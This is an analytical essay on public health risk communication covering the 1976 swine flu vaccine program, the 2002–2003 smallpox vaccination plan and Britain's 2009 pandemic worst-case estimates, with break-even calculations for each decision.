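Guillain-Barré syndrome is a rare illness in which the immune system attacks the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, causing weakness and sometimes paralysis. It often follows an ordinary infection. According to *Simulation Study of the Effect of Influenza and Influenza Vaccination on Risk*, about a quarter of patients need intensive care because their breathing fails, 10 to 20 percent are permanently disabled, and about 4 percent die within a year.

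CDC found cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome among vaccinated people through an unusually thorough system it had set up to look for side effects. Epidemiologists disagreed about whether the vaccine was causing the cases or doctors were finding more because they were looking harder, and most concluded that there were more cases than chance would explain. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* gives the estimate that later became standard, which is that vaccinated people had 7.6 times the usual risk, or about ten extra cases per million vaccinations.

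For 45 million people, that comes to about 450 extra cases. If 4 percent of those patients died, the vaccine caused about 18 deaths. Other estimates of the syndrome's death rate range from 3 to 10 percent, which would mean 14 to 45 deaths. Published accounts are less precise. In *Swine flu of 1976* (Bulletin of the World Health Organization, 2009), an interviewer mentions "about 30 deaths" from the vaccine, and Fineberg speaks of "dozens" of Guillain-Barré cases, perhaps meaning those known when the program stopped.

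Sencer and Millar still considered the causal link between the vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome unclear in 2006. *Interpretation of vaccine associated neurological adverse events* reports that later flu vaccines carry little or no added risk of the syndrome, and nobody has established what was different in 1976. But a sevenfold increase is much too large to be chance, and if the vaccine wasn't the cause, closer surveillance would have to account for nearly all of it.

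Officials had some warning of this kind of harm. In July 1976 the advisory committee on vaccines listed neurological disorders among the possible reactions to flu shots, based on about a dozen reports since the early 1950s. CDC left these disorders off the form that people signed before vaccination. The form said only that "the possibility of severe or potentially fatal reactions exists" and that such reactions were rare. Officials therefore described the vaccine's risk to the public in vague words, as they had the flu's.

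Sencer and Millar attribute the decision to stop the program to the absence of swine flu. If the virus had been spreading, the vaccine's protection would have far outweighed a small risk of paralysis, but with more than 40 million people vaccinated and no sign of the virus, any risk was too much. Critics had been making nearly the same argument since the spring. The vaccine's likely benefit changed little between October and December, but its harms became apparent in that time.

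### The bill

Sencer and Millar put the program's budget at $137 million, slightly above the $135 million Congress voted. Many people believed the budget was $1.9 billion, because newspapers had quoted the total of the larger spending bill that contained it. In his testimony to Congress, *The Swine Flu Program*, the GAO official Gregory Ahart (1977) reported spending of $103 million from the federal appropriation by September 1977, an estimated $24 million from states and localities, and $0.5 million for federal staff borrowed from other work. The total was about $128 million, not counting compensation.

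Claimants were seeking more than $300 million in compensation by March 1977 and more than $1.5 billion by September. By the end of 1978 they had filed over 3,300 claims for about $3.2 billion, and the government had paid 11 of them, for about $36,600 in all. Neither total is a good guide to the final cost, because most claims were still pending. Andrew Varga, for example, was vaccinated on October 31, 1976, and developed Guillain-Barré syndrome. The government denied his claim in January 1979, and in *Varga v. United States* (1983) a federal court in Ohio was still deciding whether the vaccine had caused his illness.

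The program also disrupted other public health work, which the accounts did not reflect. Staats found that one large city had postponed its school immunizations, that a county had suspended diabetes screening, and that CDC had cut back the expansion of a promising new strategy against measles. He did not try to measure the harm to health.

### The Schoenbaum study

On September 30, the day before the injections started, Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) published the academic survey in which some of the advisers had anonymously given their private odds. They had used the Delphi method, a procedure for collecting and combining experts' judgments, to estimate how likely an epidemic was and what it would be like. They then calculated which vaccination programs would be worth their cost.

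*From jurisdiction to veridiction* (Zhikharevich and Paul, 2025), a history of the economics of vaccination, explains why this was unusual. CDC had produced cost-benefit studies since the 1960s, mostly to defend programs it had already chosen. A former CDC employee recalled of its tuberculosis work that the answer "came before the analysis was ever done". Schoenbaum and colleagues instead asked under what conditions universal vaccination would make sense.

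They estimated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion without preventive measures, including $3 billion among high-risk people. They then considered a 10 percent chance of an epidemic, with vaccine costing 50 cents a person to buy and another 50 cents to administer. On those figures, offering the vaccine to everyone did not yield the greatest net benefit, but there was no economic reason to limit it to the high-risk group either. A program for adults 25 and over was justified if more than 59 percent of them accepted the vaccine.

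A rough calculation with the break-even formula, p > C/(rL), shows how a universal program can be worth having and still be too big. At $1 a person, vaccinating the 213 million people in Sencer's plan costs $213 million. HEW expected the vaccine to protect 70 to 90 percent of those who took it. If it protects 80 percent, and 59 percent of people accept it, the program averts 0.59 × 0.80, or about 47 percent, of the loss. The 58 million people in federal health programs stand in for the high-risk group. The last column uses the program's actual acceptance rate.

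| Choice | Cost | Loss at stake | Break-even probability, 59 percent accept | Break-even probability, 22 percent accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate everyone instead of no one | $213 million | $6 billion | 7.5 percent | 20 percent |
| Vaccinate only the high-risk group instead of no one | $58 million | $3 billion | 4 percent | 11 percent |
| Extend vaccination from the high-risk group to everyone | $155 million | $3 billion | 11 percent | 29 percent |

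At a 10 percent chance of an epidemic and 59 percent acceptance, vaccinating everyone is better than vaccinating no one, but only because the high-risk group accounts for so much of the benefit. Extending the program to everyone else costs slightly more than it saves. Leaving out people under 25 improves the result, because healthy children needed two doses and seldom suffered severe complications. Sencer and Millar object that young children are now thought to play a major part in spreading flu, so vaccinating them would also have protected adults.

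Acceptance fell well short of 59 percent. About 120 million Americans were 25 or older, so even if all 45 million injections had gone to them, fewer than 40 percent would have been vaccinated. The last column is somewhat too harsh, though, because many more people would have sought vaccination if swine flu had appeared.

### Inject or store

From the spring onward, critics urged HEW to make the vaccine and store it until swine flu appeared elsewhere. They argued that several outbreaks had preceded every earlier pandemic and that a worldwide surveillance network had found none since Fort Dix. HEW replied, as CDC's staff had in May, that stored vaccine would come too late, because in earlier pandemics major US outbreaks had begun, on average, less than six months after the virus was first isolated. HEW also thought that small, undetected outbreaks might already be "seeding" the population.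 Sencer and Millar point to 1918, when an outbreak at Fort Riley, Kansas, in April came several months before the widespread epidemics.

The same formula can compare injecting everyone in advance with storing the vaccine. Administering it at 50 cents a person costs $107 million, and CDC had estimated that storage would cost $7 million to $8 million, so injecting in advance costs about $100 million more. If stored vaccine, because it arrives late, would avert only half as much of the loss as vaccine given in advance, injecting early averts an extra $1.4 billion in a pandemic, and the break-even probability is about 7 percent.

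In March, a 10 percent chance of a pandemic would have cleared that threshold. But the choice between injecting the vaccine and storing it could wait until the vaccine was ready, and the chance of a pandemic was falling in the meantime. HEW's figure of under six months meant that a pandemic following the usual pattern would have reached the United States by about August. Even if a coming pandemic had a 50 percent chance of staying hidden until October, an initial estimate of 10 percent should have dropped to about 5 percent by then, and an initial estimate of 20 percent to about 11 percent. The economic case for injecting everyone in October therefore required an initial estimate from the top of the advisers' range and low confidence that surveillance would have detected a coming pandemic by then.

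HEW's side has two better arguments. The first is that a pandemic could have been much more severe. If it had a 5 percent chance of costing thirty times as much, roughly the ratio between the death rates of 1918 and 1968, the average loss would be nearly $15 billion and the threshold would drop to about 3 percent. The second is that studies of this kind usually valued an early death only by the earnings lost, which is much less than most people would pay to prevent one.

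The case for early injection is even stronger if only deaths are counted. At 59 percent acceptance, the 1976 rate of Guillain-Barré syndrome implies about 1,260 extra cases and 50 deaths. On the same assumptions, vaccinating early instead of late would have saved about 7,800 lives in a pandemic like that of 1968, which killed about 33,000 Americans. Early injection would therefore prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if the chance of such a pandemic was above about 0.6 percent. An official willing to spend heavily to save a life could have defended the October start even if the side effect had been known in advance.

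Sencer's "minimum response", under which the government would have bought vaccine only for people in federal health programs, compared well on cost. It focused on many of the people most likely to die, and the combined vaccine planned for high-risk people also protected them against A/Victoria, the strain experts expected that winter. Neustadt and Fineberg think a version of it would have served the country well even if swine flu had returned. But buying vaccine for only 58 million people would have left little for anyone else in an emergency, because manufacturers could not restart production quickly. The government could have avoided this weakness by having enough vaccine made for everyone, vaccinating the high-risk group and storing the rest until a trigger, such as a second outbreak.

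Such a plan would have relied on a fast campaign. Leading skeptics in the states told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned a campaign and vaccinated people within two months if swine flu had reappeared. The actual campaign took ten weeks to reach 22 percent of the country, which supports HEW's doubts. But vaccine was scarce, and there was no visible danger to make people hurry.

### Why the World Health Organization waited

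The World Health Organization (WHO) brought flu experts from more than a dozen countries to Geneva on April 7 and 8. They recommended closer surveillance and listed "storage in bulk" as the first option for countries that made the vaccine. Dehner (2010), in *WHO Knows Best?*, argues that this advice owed a good deal to what other countries were able to do, although it looks like the judgment Washington should have reached.

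Few countries could make much vaccine. The British manufacturer produced just over a million doses a year and might have reached three million by running its factory around the clock. D. A. Henderson, who led WHO's smallpox campaign and met European manufacturers about the new virus, remembered that "the capacity was zilch". He wrote to Neustadt in 1979 that the advice might look sound in retrospect but was "borne of necessity". WHO also feared that countries without enough ordinary vaccine would turn to vaccines made from live, weakened virus, which could mutate and spread.

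Dehner found that successive drafts of the Geneva report made the danger sound milder. The editors cut a reference to "man-to-man" spread from the opening speech. They also highlighted a British experiment in which researchers infected six volunteers. One became moderately ill, two became mildly ill and three had no noticeable illness. The researchers had first grown the virus in eggs, which probably weakened it, and several experts thought the result meant little.

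Dowdle, who helped draft the report, denied that national policy had dictated the science. He told Dehner that he fully agreed with the outcome, because even poor surveillance should have found something by April. Both accounts can be partly right. The lack of further cases was evidence for waiting, and countries short of vaccine had a reason to emphasize it. The United States could vaccinate everyone, which made it easier to act on the threat.

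Dehner also argues that if a pandemic had come, WHO's advice would have repeated the failures of 1957 and 1968, when vaccine arrived too late. The argument is probably right for countries that waited to start production, but it is less convincing for a country with a full stockpile, which no country had in 1957 or 1968.

Pressure also affected what WHO said in public. On the day Ford announced the program, a WHO official said the organization was "surprised" by it, but by the next day WHO had endorsed it. An anonymous American adviser told a reporter, "We had to beat the hell out of them."

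### The verdict on 1976

Thirty years later, Sencer and Millar defended the program, arguing that when lives are at risk, it is better to err by doing too much than by doing too little. They thought it was better to risk money than lives, and that the government had been right to put protecting the public first. They conceded that the decision to start vaccinating on the evidence of Fort Dix deserved "serious question and debate".

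Most critics agreed that it was sensible to make the vaccine but objected to giving it to people when the virus had not spread further. In the Bulletin interview, Fineberg called the single "go or no-go" decision the program's fundamental flaw. He also thought it would have been unwise to ignore the threat, which he compared to leaving a house uninsured because it probably won't burn down this year.

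The critics have the better case. Buying the vaccine was justified at almost any probability of a pandemic the advisers had in mind, because production had to start right away and a pandemic would have cost billions. The March promise to inject everyone was an overreaction whatever the probability, because Ford could have ordered the vaccine and the preparations and waited until September to decide on mass vaccination without reducing protection. The October start is a closer call. It was reasonable for high-risk people, but hard to justify for healthy young people unless officials still thought a pandemic fairly likely or were willing to pay a great deal for each life saved.

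The damage to trust is harder to assess. Four days after the program stopped, the *New York Times* published an opinion article headed "Swine Flu Fiasco", and people kept using the label. In February 1977 Califano dismissed Sencer. He also allowed vaccination of high-risk people to resume, because A/Victoria had broken out in a Miami nursing home and the only vaccine against it also contained the swine flu component. Fineberg said in 2009 that sticking to the original plan had damaged CDC's long-term credibility. But he and Neustadt wrote in 1978 that the effect on the general public seemed small, and that nobody had good information about it. They saw the damage mainly among doctors, journalists, members of Congress and the officials themselves.

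Staats mainly recommended that when HEW had to decide on very limited scientific data, it should set key points in advance for formally reevaluating the program. He wrote that HEW had recognized that an epidemic became less likely as months passed without an outbreak, but had never formally reconsidered whether to continue. Sencer answered that officials had reviewed the program three times, in June, July and December. Neustadt and Fineberg accept at most the December review as a real one. Vague language also made reviews harder because, as Fineberg pointed out, an event is still "possible" when its chance falls from one in ten to one in a million.

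The dispute with the insurers gave HEW an unplanned opportunity for such a review. Vaccination could not begin until October, and by then the Southern Hemisphere's winter had passed without swine flu. HEW spent September settling contracts and package inserts.

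## Smallpox vaccination in the United States, 2002 and 2003

On December 13, 2002, President George W. Bush announced a smallpox vaccination plan. For most Americans, it matched what critics of the swine flu program had wanted in 1976. The government had bought enough vaccine for everyone and would store it unless there was an attack. But it would vaccinate soldiers in advance and offer the vaccine to the health workers likely to see the first patients.

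Smallpox kills about 30 percent of the people who catch it. The World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980, after which only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, were supposed to keep the virus. After the terrorist attacks of 2001, American officials feared that a hostile government or a terrorist group had it too.

### "Possible" but not "imminent"

In his *Remarks Announcing the Smallpox Vaccination Plan* (2002), Bush said the government had "no information that a smallpox attack is imminent" but that it was prudent to prepare for the possibility. Tommy Thompson, the secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS, the successor to HEW), said at a White House briefing afterward, "Since a smallpox release is possible, we must prepare" (reproduced in the U.S. Embassy in Tokyo's *Officials Detail Smallpox Vaccination Plans*). Stallones had made much the same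 argument in 1976.

Unlike Stallones, the officials did estimate the harm the vaccine could do. Anthony Fauci, director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, said at the same briefing to expect 14 to 52 life-threatening reactions per million people vaccinated, or between about 1 in 70,000 and 1 in 20,000. A nurse deciding whether to volunteer could not weigh that risk against the chance of an attack, because "possible" and "not imminent" fit almost any probability.

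The government's vaccine advisers had little more information about the risk. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which Sencer had consulted in 1976, discussed smallpox in June 2002. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program*, officials had told the committee that the risk was "low but not zero". The committee's chairman, John Modlin, said, "We obviously can't put a number on that." The Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, set up a panel at CDC's request to review the program while it was under way.

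### Even odds of what?

US intelligence agencies did put odds on one part of the threat. The key judgments of their secret October 2002 estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, include the sentence "Chances are even that smallpox is part of Iraq's offensive BW [biological weapons] program." Kent would have approved of this wording because it can only mean about 50 percent.

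But those odds covered only whether Iraq had the virus, not whether it would use it. The agencies had low confidence in their ability to judge whether Saddam Hussein would secretly attack the United States. They thought Iraq was holding back for the moment because it feared giving Washington a stronger reason for war, but would probably attempt such attacks if the regime believed an invasion that threatened its survival was unavoidable. The danger therefore depended partly on the actions of the United States, which was preparing to invade.

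Getting from possession to an attack takes several more steps. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an Iraq with smallpox had a 10 percent chance of trying to use it against Americans at home, and that an attempt had a 20 percent chance of succeeding. The chance of a successful attack is then

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01

or 1 percent. A listener who heard only "chances are even" might have come away with a figure fifty times too high.

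In a July 2004 passage reproduced by OnTheIssues, the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the intelligence it had received did not support the 50 percent estimate. TIME's *Was Smallpox Overhyped?* reported that the CIA now admitted having no evidence that Iraq had ever weaponized smallpox. If the chance that Iraq had the virus falls from 50 percent to 5 percent, the 1 percent figure above falls to 0.1 percent. However, news reports in 2002 also named North Korea as a suspect, and the government never disclosed which intelligence had shaped the vaccination plan.

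### From 20,000 people to 10 million

In June 2002 the advisers recommended vaccinating only the teams that would investigate the first cases and the staff of designated smallpox hospitals. Modlin suggested this meant up to 20,000 people. In July the *New York Times* reported that the government was considering vaccinating half a million. The Institute of Medicine's *Policy Context of Smallpox Preparedness* describes a divided administration in which Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly wanted widespread vaccination before any attack, while D. A. Henderson, by then advising Thompson, opposed it on safety grounds.

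The advisers raised their own figure to 500,000 in October, reasonably expecting that people with smallpox would go to the nearest emergency room rather than a designated hospital. But Modlin called the number a "back-of-the-envelope" calculation, based on about 100 people at each of roughly 5,100 hospitals, and some observers suspected pressure from the White House.

The final plan went much further. CDC would vaccinate about 500,000 health workers in 30 days, then offer the vaccine to as many as 10 million more health workers, police officers and firefighters. After that, members of the public who insisted could get it, although the government advised against it. The Institute of Medicine found that nobody had explained the reasoning behind the later stages to the people who would carry them out. Nor had anyone explained why the first stage should take 30 days if no attack was imminent.

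### The Bozzette model

In January 2003, the month vaccinations began, Samuel Bozzette and colleagues published *A Model for a Smallpox-Vaccination Policy* in the New England Journal of Medicine. They described several ways the virus might be released, simulated its spread under different policies, and added up the deaths from smallpox and from the vaccine, but they did not estimate how likely an attack was. They based their assumptions about spread on European and North American outbreaks since the Second World War.

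One policy was to wait for an attack, then isolate patients and vaccinate their contacts. Another was to vaccinate health workers across the country beforehand. Bozzette and colleagues expected those vaccinations to kill 25 people. The break-even formula applies here with deaths in place of dollars, so C is 25 deaths and rL is the number of lives that early vaccination would save in an attack.

| Type of release | Expected deaths if the government waits | Chance of attack above which vaccinating health workers early saves lives |
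|---|---|---|
| Release from a laboratory | 7 | None |
| Deliberately infected people | 19 | None |
| Attack on a building | 300 | 22 percent |
| Low-impact airport attack | 2,735 | About 2 to 4 percent |
| High-impact airport attack | 54,728 | 0.2 percent |

Bozzette and colleagues gave the thresholds of 22 percent and 0.2 percent, and the other entries in the last column follow from their figures. In the two smallest scenarios, the vaccine would kill more people than the virus, so early vaccination could not save lives on balance even if the release were certain. The 22 percent threshold for the building attack implies that early vaccination would save about 114 lives (25/114 = 0.22), and the 0.2 percent threshold for the high-impact airport attack implies about 12,500. The range for the low-impact attack assumes that early vaccination would prevent a similar share of deaths as in the building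 and high-impact airport attacks.

Vaccinating the public as well as health workers would raise deaths from the vaccine by 457, to 482. It could prevent at most the 42,000 or so deaths that a high-impact airport attack would still cause after health workers had been vaccinated. Public vaccination would therefore be expected to save more lives than it took only if the chance of such an attack were at least 1.1 percent, and in practice higher, since no campaign would save everyone. Bozzette and colleagues also found that vaccinating everyone in an attacked region straight after the attack would add little to the benefit of isolating patients and vaccinating their contacts.

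This analysis was useful even to a decision-maker who had no idea of the true probability. Bush's policy of vaccinating health workers but not the public made sense if the chance of a high-impact airport attack was between about 0.2 percent (1 in 500) and 1 percent or somewhat more. An official could ask the intelligence agencies whether they thought the chance was above or below 1 in 500, which is easier to answer than what the probability is. The phrase "low but not zero" didn't help, because 0.05 percent and 5 percent are both low but call for different policies.

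The two risks can also be considered together. With a 5 percent chance of a building attack and a 0.1 percent chance of a high-impact airport attack, early vaccination saves on average about 6 lives from the building attack and 12 or 13 from the airport attack, fewer in total than the 25 deaths it causes. If the chance of the airport attack doubles to 0.2 percent, the total saved rises above 25.

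Officials would still have had to make a hard judgment about severity, since the model's threshold for a building attack is 110 times its threshold for a high-impact airport attack. The model counted only deaths, not illness, money or the work that health departments would have to put aside. The 25 deaths also imply a program that reached millions of workers. At Fauci's rates, 500,000 vaccinations would cause only 7 to 26 life-threatening reactions, and most of the people affected would presumably survive. A smaller program for the most exposed staff would have caused fewer deaths and probably had a lower threshold.

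### How the program faded

Four doctors in Connecticut received the first civilian vaccinations on January 24, 2003. GAO's *Smallpox Vaccination* (2003) reports that CDC had counted 31,297 vaccinated people by April 4, about 6 percent of the target. CDC then said that as few as 50,000 might be enough, but did not formally change the target. CDC's *Adverse Events Following Civilian Smallpox Vaccination* gives the total for 2003 as 39,213.

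By the end of March, two civilian women and a man in the military program had died of heart attacks after being vaccinated, and doctors were also finding inflammation of the heart muscle or the sac around it. Vaccinations then fell from between 3,000 and 5,000 a week to fewer than 1,500, and to a few hundred a week by the end of April. In August 2004, only five people were vaccinated. The Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) notes that later study found no more heart attacks than chance would explain.

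The vaccine probably caused the heart inflammation. *A Prospective Study of the Incidence of Myocarditis/Pericarditis* cites a rate of 16.1 cases per 100,000 among service members vaccinated for the first time, about 7.5 times the usual rate. The relative increase in Guillain-Barré syndrome after the 1976 swine flu vaccine was similar. Civilian doctors reported 21 suspected or probable cases of heart inflammation among 37,901 people, or about 55 per 100,000. At those two rates, vaccinating 10 million people would have caused roughly 1,600 to 5,500 cases. Most of the civilian cases were mild and none was fatal, according to *Concerns over cardiovascular manifestations associated with monkeypox immunization*.

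*Adverse events associated with smallpox vaccination in the United States, January-October 2003* (2005) reported a total of 100 serious events among civilians through October 2003, including 85 hospitalizations, 10 life-threatening illnesses and 3 deaths. Some of these would have happened without vaccination. Fauci's range implied at most two life-threatening reactions among the civilians vaccinated. The risk was less well understood than his figures suggested, because they came from decades-old studies that did not predict the heart problems.

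Injured volunteers also had no clear way to get compensation, which the Congressional Research Service's *Smallpox Vaccine Injury Compensation* calls a major obstacle to the program. The Homeland Security Act had protected manufacturers and clinics by making the federal government the defendant in lawsuits over the vaccine. A nurse who fell ill had to rely on workers' compensation, and the rules varied by state and employer. PBS (2003) reported that on March 6 the administration proposed paying $262,100 for a death or permanent total disability and up to $50,000, plus medical expenses, for lesser injuries. Bush signed a compensation law on April 30, but few people were still volunteering by then, and volunteering did not recover after the law passed.

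CDC had estimated a cost of $10 to $15 per vaccination. In later surveys, associations of state and local health officials found average costs of $265 and $204, so the 39,213 vaccinations probably cost $8 million to $10 million. In May HHS offered the states another $100 million. The disruption to other health work may have mattered more than the expense. In a March 2003 survey, 79 percent of local health agencies said the smallpox work had hurt their other preparations for bioterrorism, and some departments delayed childhood immunizations.

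### Why health workers declined

In two surveys of health workers in late 2002, mostly emergency department staff, 61 and 73 percent said they were willing to be vaccinated. The Institute of Medicine concluded that many later refused because they knew the vaccine's risks but had too little information about the risk of smallpox. One hospital executive worried that the government was hiding evidence of something worse. Others concluded instead that there was no reason to take the vaccine.

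The missing odds were only one cause. The news about heart problems explains the collapse in late March better than vague wording does, and the end of major combat in Iraq probably contributed. But the program was already failing before the heart cases became news, since even at 5,000 vaccinations a week, reaching 500,000 would have taken nearly two years. Worries about compensation partly explain the slow start. Relias Media's *Wise or ill-advised?* reports another explanation from William Bicknell, a public health professor who favored wider vaccination. He pointed out that the White House and HHS had rejected the advice of CDC and its advisers and then asked the same people to carry out the plan.

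Stating the odds of an attack might not have persuaded more people to be vaccinated. If officials had put the chance of a major attack at 1 in 1,000, many volunteers would have declined, and according to Bozzette and colleagues' figures they would have been right to. Volunteers also bore the whole risk of the vaccine, while much of the benefit would have gone to patients and the wider public. With stated odds, however, the government could have chosen a program of the right size and told people what it was for. Instead, it started a program for up to 10.5 million workers on the basis that an attack was "possible", and fewer than one in ten of the first 500,000 took part. The armed forces, which could order people to be vaccinated, had vaccinated about 627,000 by mid-2004.

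One university health system answered Alexander's question by deciding to vaccinate staff only if a case of smallpox appeared anywhere in the world, if the state or federal government reported a serious risk, or if someone found stocks of the virus outside the two approved laboratories. Waiting left staff with less protection. Vaccination within three days of exposure prevents smallpox or makes it milder in most people, according to GAO, but staff who treated the first patients might not recognize the disease in time.

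### The case for secrecy

Unlike their predecessors in 1976, officials had a security reason not to publish a probability of attack. The figure could have told Iraq or a terrorist group how much American intelligence agencies knew, and a very low one could have revealed that they had no good sources. The Institute of Medicine accepted that classified information limited what CDC could disclose, and suggested that CDC may not have seen all of it.

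This justifies keeping the sources secret, and perhaps the exact odds, but not the rest of the reasoning. The government could have published the break-even probabilities, which depend on medical data rather than intelligence. It could also have said that officials with access to the intelligence judged the chance of a large attack to be above the threshold for vaccinating health workers and below the one for vaccinating the public. An enemy would have learned little beyond what Bush's choice of policy already suggested. Volunteers would still have had to trust the officials' judgment, but they would have known what it was.

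Secrecy is an even weaker excuse for what the government did after the invasion. In September 2003 the American-led team searching Iraq reported no evidence of smallpox there, but the government neither lowered nor confirmed its assessment of the threat. The advisers had recommended in June that vaccination go no further than the response teams, and the Institute of Medicine's panel had twice asked for a pause, but CDC kept the program open.

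Storing vaccine for the whole country and vaccinating a small group of responders were both sensible precautions. Whether half a million was too many in December 2002 depends on the probability of an attack, which officials either never estimated or never disclosed. It was not absurd, a year after September 11, to believe there was a 1 in 500 chance of a very large attack. By the fall of 2003 the case for continuing was much weaker, and health workers had mostly stopped volunteering months before.

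## The 2009 flu pandemic and its worst-case figures

A number can mislead readers as badly as a phrase if they don't know what it represents. On July 16, 2009, the British government published a "reasonable worst case" of 65,000 deaths from a new strain of swine flu. The term means a severe but plausible scenario used for planning, not a forecast. By March 2010, the country had recorded 457 deaths.

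The virus, a type of H1N1, spread around the world within weeks of its discovery in Mexico and the United States in April 2009. Officials therefore knew, as they had not in 1976, that a pandemic would come, but they still had to guess how bad it would be.

### A scale that measured spread

The World Health Organization (WHO) rated flu threats on a scale of six phases. The physician Deirdre Hine (2010) describes the scale in *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*, her review of the British response for the country's health ministers. Phase 4 meant that a new virus was causing outbreaks in a community. Phase 5 meant that it was spreading between people in at least two countries in one WHO region, and phase 6 that it was also causing community outbreaks in another region. None of the phases depended on the death rate. WHO moved to phase 4 on April 27, to phase 5 two days later and to phase 6, a pandemic,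 on June 11.

By that day WHO had counted 28,774 cases and 144 deaths, according to UN News (2009). WHO's press release *Influenza A (H1N1)* (2009) stressed that phase 6 was "not a statement about the severity of the virus". WHO rated the severity as moderate and advised countries to adapt their plans accordingly. WHO's *What is phase 6?* (2009) explained that most people recovered without medical care and that national levels of severe illness looked similar to those in ordinary flu seasons.

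WHO therefore stated spread and severity separately, unlike Sencer's memo. But only the rating for spread had automatic consequences. In 2007 Britain had signed "sleeping" contracts with two vaccine makers, GlaxoSmithKline and Baxter, which gave it a share of their production once WHO declared phase 6. Even a very mild virus would have activated the contracts if it had spread far enough.

The contracts allowed anything from 30 million to 132 million doses, so the declaration did not determine the size of the order. On June 17 ministers chose the maximum, enough to give everyone in the country two doses.

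Many people also took the word "pandemic" to mean a deadly disease. Governments had spent years preparing for H5N1, a bird flu that killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it. In 2008, Britain ranked pandemic flu as the greatest risk it faced. In his 2009 interview with the Bulletin of the World Health Organization, Fineberg said an ideal scale would cover likelihood, expected spread and expected severity. He also wanted officials to leave room to explain moving down the scale as well as up.

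### How 65,000 became a headline

The first reports from Mexico were frightening, with 149 deaths among 878 reported cases, or 17 percent, by April 27, although laboratories had confirmed the virus in only 18 of the deaths. This calculation overstates the death rate if doctors miss mild cases. If the true number of infections is ten times the number counted, the true death rate is a tenth of the calculated one. Hine found that the main obstacle to good forecasts was the unknown number of infections, since many infected people had no symptoms.

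At the end of June the government's scientific advisers asked their modelers for new figures that hospitals and local authorities could plan around. The modelers assumed that up to 30 percent of the population, or 19 million people, would fall ill and that between 0.1 and 0.35 percent of them would die. The top of both ranges gives

19 million × 0.0035 = 66,500

which is close to the published 65,000. With the same number of cases, the lower death rate gives 19,000.

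England's chief medical officer, Liam Donaldson, told reporters that the larger figure was not a prediction. *The Times* nevertheless began its story by saying that "at least" 63,000 people would die, which turned an upper limit into a minimum. It later changed the wording to "up to", as the blog Avian Flu Diary (2009) recorded. That evening, the BBC's medical correspondent, Fergus Walsh (2009), wrote in *Time for concern, not panic* that journalists given a range tend to go for the extremes.

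The government then cut its worst case twice. The last death rate in the table follows from the other figures in its row.

| Published in 2009 | Share of population falling ill | Highest death rate among the ill | Worst-case deaths | Deaths recorded around that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 16 | 30 percent | 0.35 percent | 65,000 | 10 (July 6) |
| September 3 | 30 percent | 0.1 percent | 19,000 | 60 (August 21) |
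| October 22 | 12 percent | About 0.013 percent | 1,000 more | 137 (October 29) |

The October figure was well below the toll of an ordinary flu season, which had been 4,000 to 8,000 deaths in recent years, according to The Independent's *Rise in swine flu cases prompts warning of tough winter for NHS*. But people remembered the first figure, and the following July The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn* described the warnings of 65,000 deaths as "far too pessimistic".

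It is unfair to judge a worst case by the actual outcome, which it should nearly always exceed. But the government had given the public no other figure to judge it by. Hine reports that the modelers forecast the second wave very accurately once the first had ended, and that the government never used those forecasts publicly. She recommended publishing best estimates regularly, which would have made any single figure less newsworthy.

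### Multiplying worst cases

Several people told Hine that the worst case was less reasonable than its name suggested, because it combined the most pessimistic value for every quantity. Suppose, to use invented figures, that there was a 10 percent chance that at least 30 percent of the population would fall ill, and a 10 percent chance that the death rate would be at least 0.35 percent. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 1 percent. The chance of at least 65,000 deaths would be somewhat higher, since a deadlier virus that infected fewer people could kill as many, but it would still be far below the 10 percent that a reader might have taken "reasonable" to mean.

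Official guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) used a worst case of around 750,000 deaths from pandemic flu, but said that combining the figures "can be misleading" and that high rates of both illness and death were unlikely. It told local planners to prepare for up to 300,000 deaths instead.

The 65,000 figure helped the planners it was meant for. By August every region of England and Wales had a plan for handling that many deaths, and those plans would have been useful in a worse pandemic. A mortuary manager can reasonably use a worst case to decide how much capacity to arrange. A minister deciding how much vaccine to buy also needs to know how likely the worst case is, and the published figures did not include a probability.

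### The vaccine order

Ministers confirmed the vaccine order a month before they published the 65,000 figure, so the figure could not have caused the order. They had made the main decision on May 11, before officials had given them a full set of options. The scientific advice on how many people to cover dated from October 2007 and concerned a stockpile against bird flu. Nobody had asked the government's behavioral scientists how many people would accept the vaccine. Ministers told Hine that, with so much unknown, buying enough for everyone was the only decision they felt comfortable making. She did not criticize them, and likened the purchase to an insurance policy.

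Britain spent £587 million on the response, on top of £655 million on preparing for a pandemic. The response money included £505 million for pharmaceuticals, which covered the vaccine, the cost of giving it and the antiviral drugs used in England. The preparation money included another £506 million for pharmaceuticals, among them antivirals stockpiled for later pandemics.

In its business case, the government valued a life saved at £1.6 million, so the £587 million response would pay for itself if it saved about 370 lives. It may not have saved that many in a pandemic with 457 recorded deaths, but the decision should be judged by whether the response looked worthwhile beforehand. Suppose the response could be expected to prevent a tenth of the deaths, since much of the vaccine would arrive after the first wave. In a pandemic that would otherwise kill 65,000 people, it would save 6,500 lives,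 worth £10.4 billion. The response would then be worth its cost if the probability of such a pandemic was at least £587 million divided by £10.4 billion, or about 6 percent. For a pandemic that would kill 19,000, the probability would have to be at least about 19 percent. For one that would kill 1,000, the response would not be worth its cost even if the pandemic were certain.

This calculation leaves out illness and lost work, which would lower the thresholds. It also uses the final bill, which was smaller than the one ministers faced in June. Even so, an official could reasonably have believed in June that a very severe pandemic had a 6 percent chance, since winter was still to come and mild cases had not been counted. By late October that belief was no longer reasonable, and the government needed a way to stop buying.

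Baxter was the only one of the government's vaccine suppliers that had agreed to a break clause, which lets a buyer end a contract early. GlaxoSmithKline had refused. In October 2009, trials showed that one dose of the GlaxoSmithKline vaccine was enough for most people aged 10 and over, which greatly reduced the amount needed. In December the government used Baxter's clause to end deliveries from the end of February. It had to negotiate with GlaxoSmithKline, and in April 2010 it agreed to take just under 35 million of the 90 million doses it had ordered.

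### The charge of exaggeration

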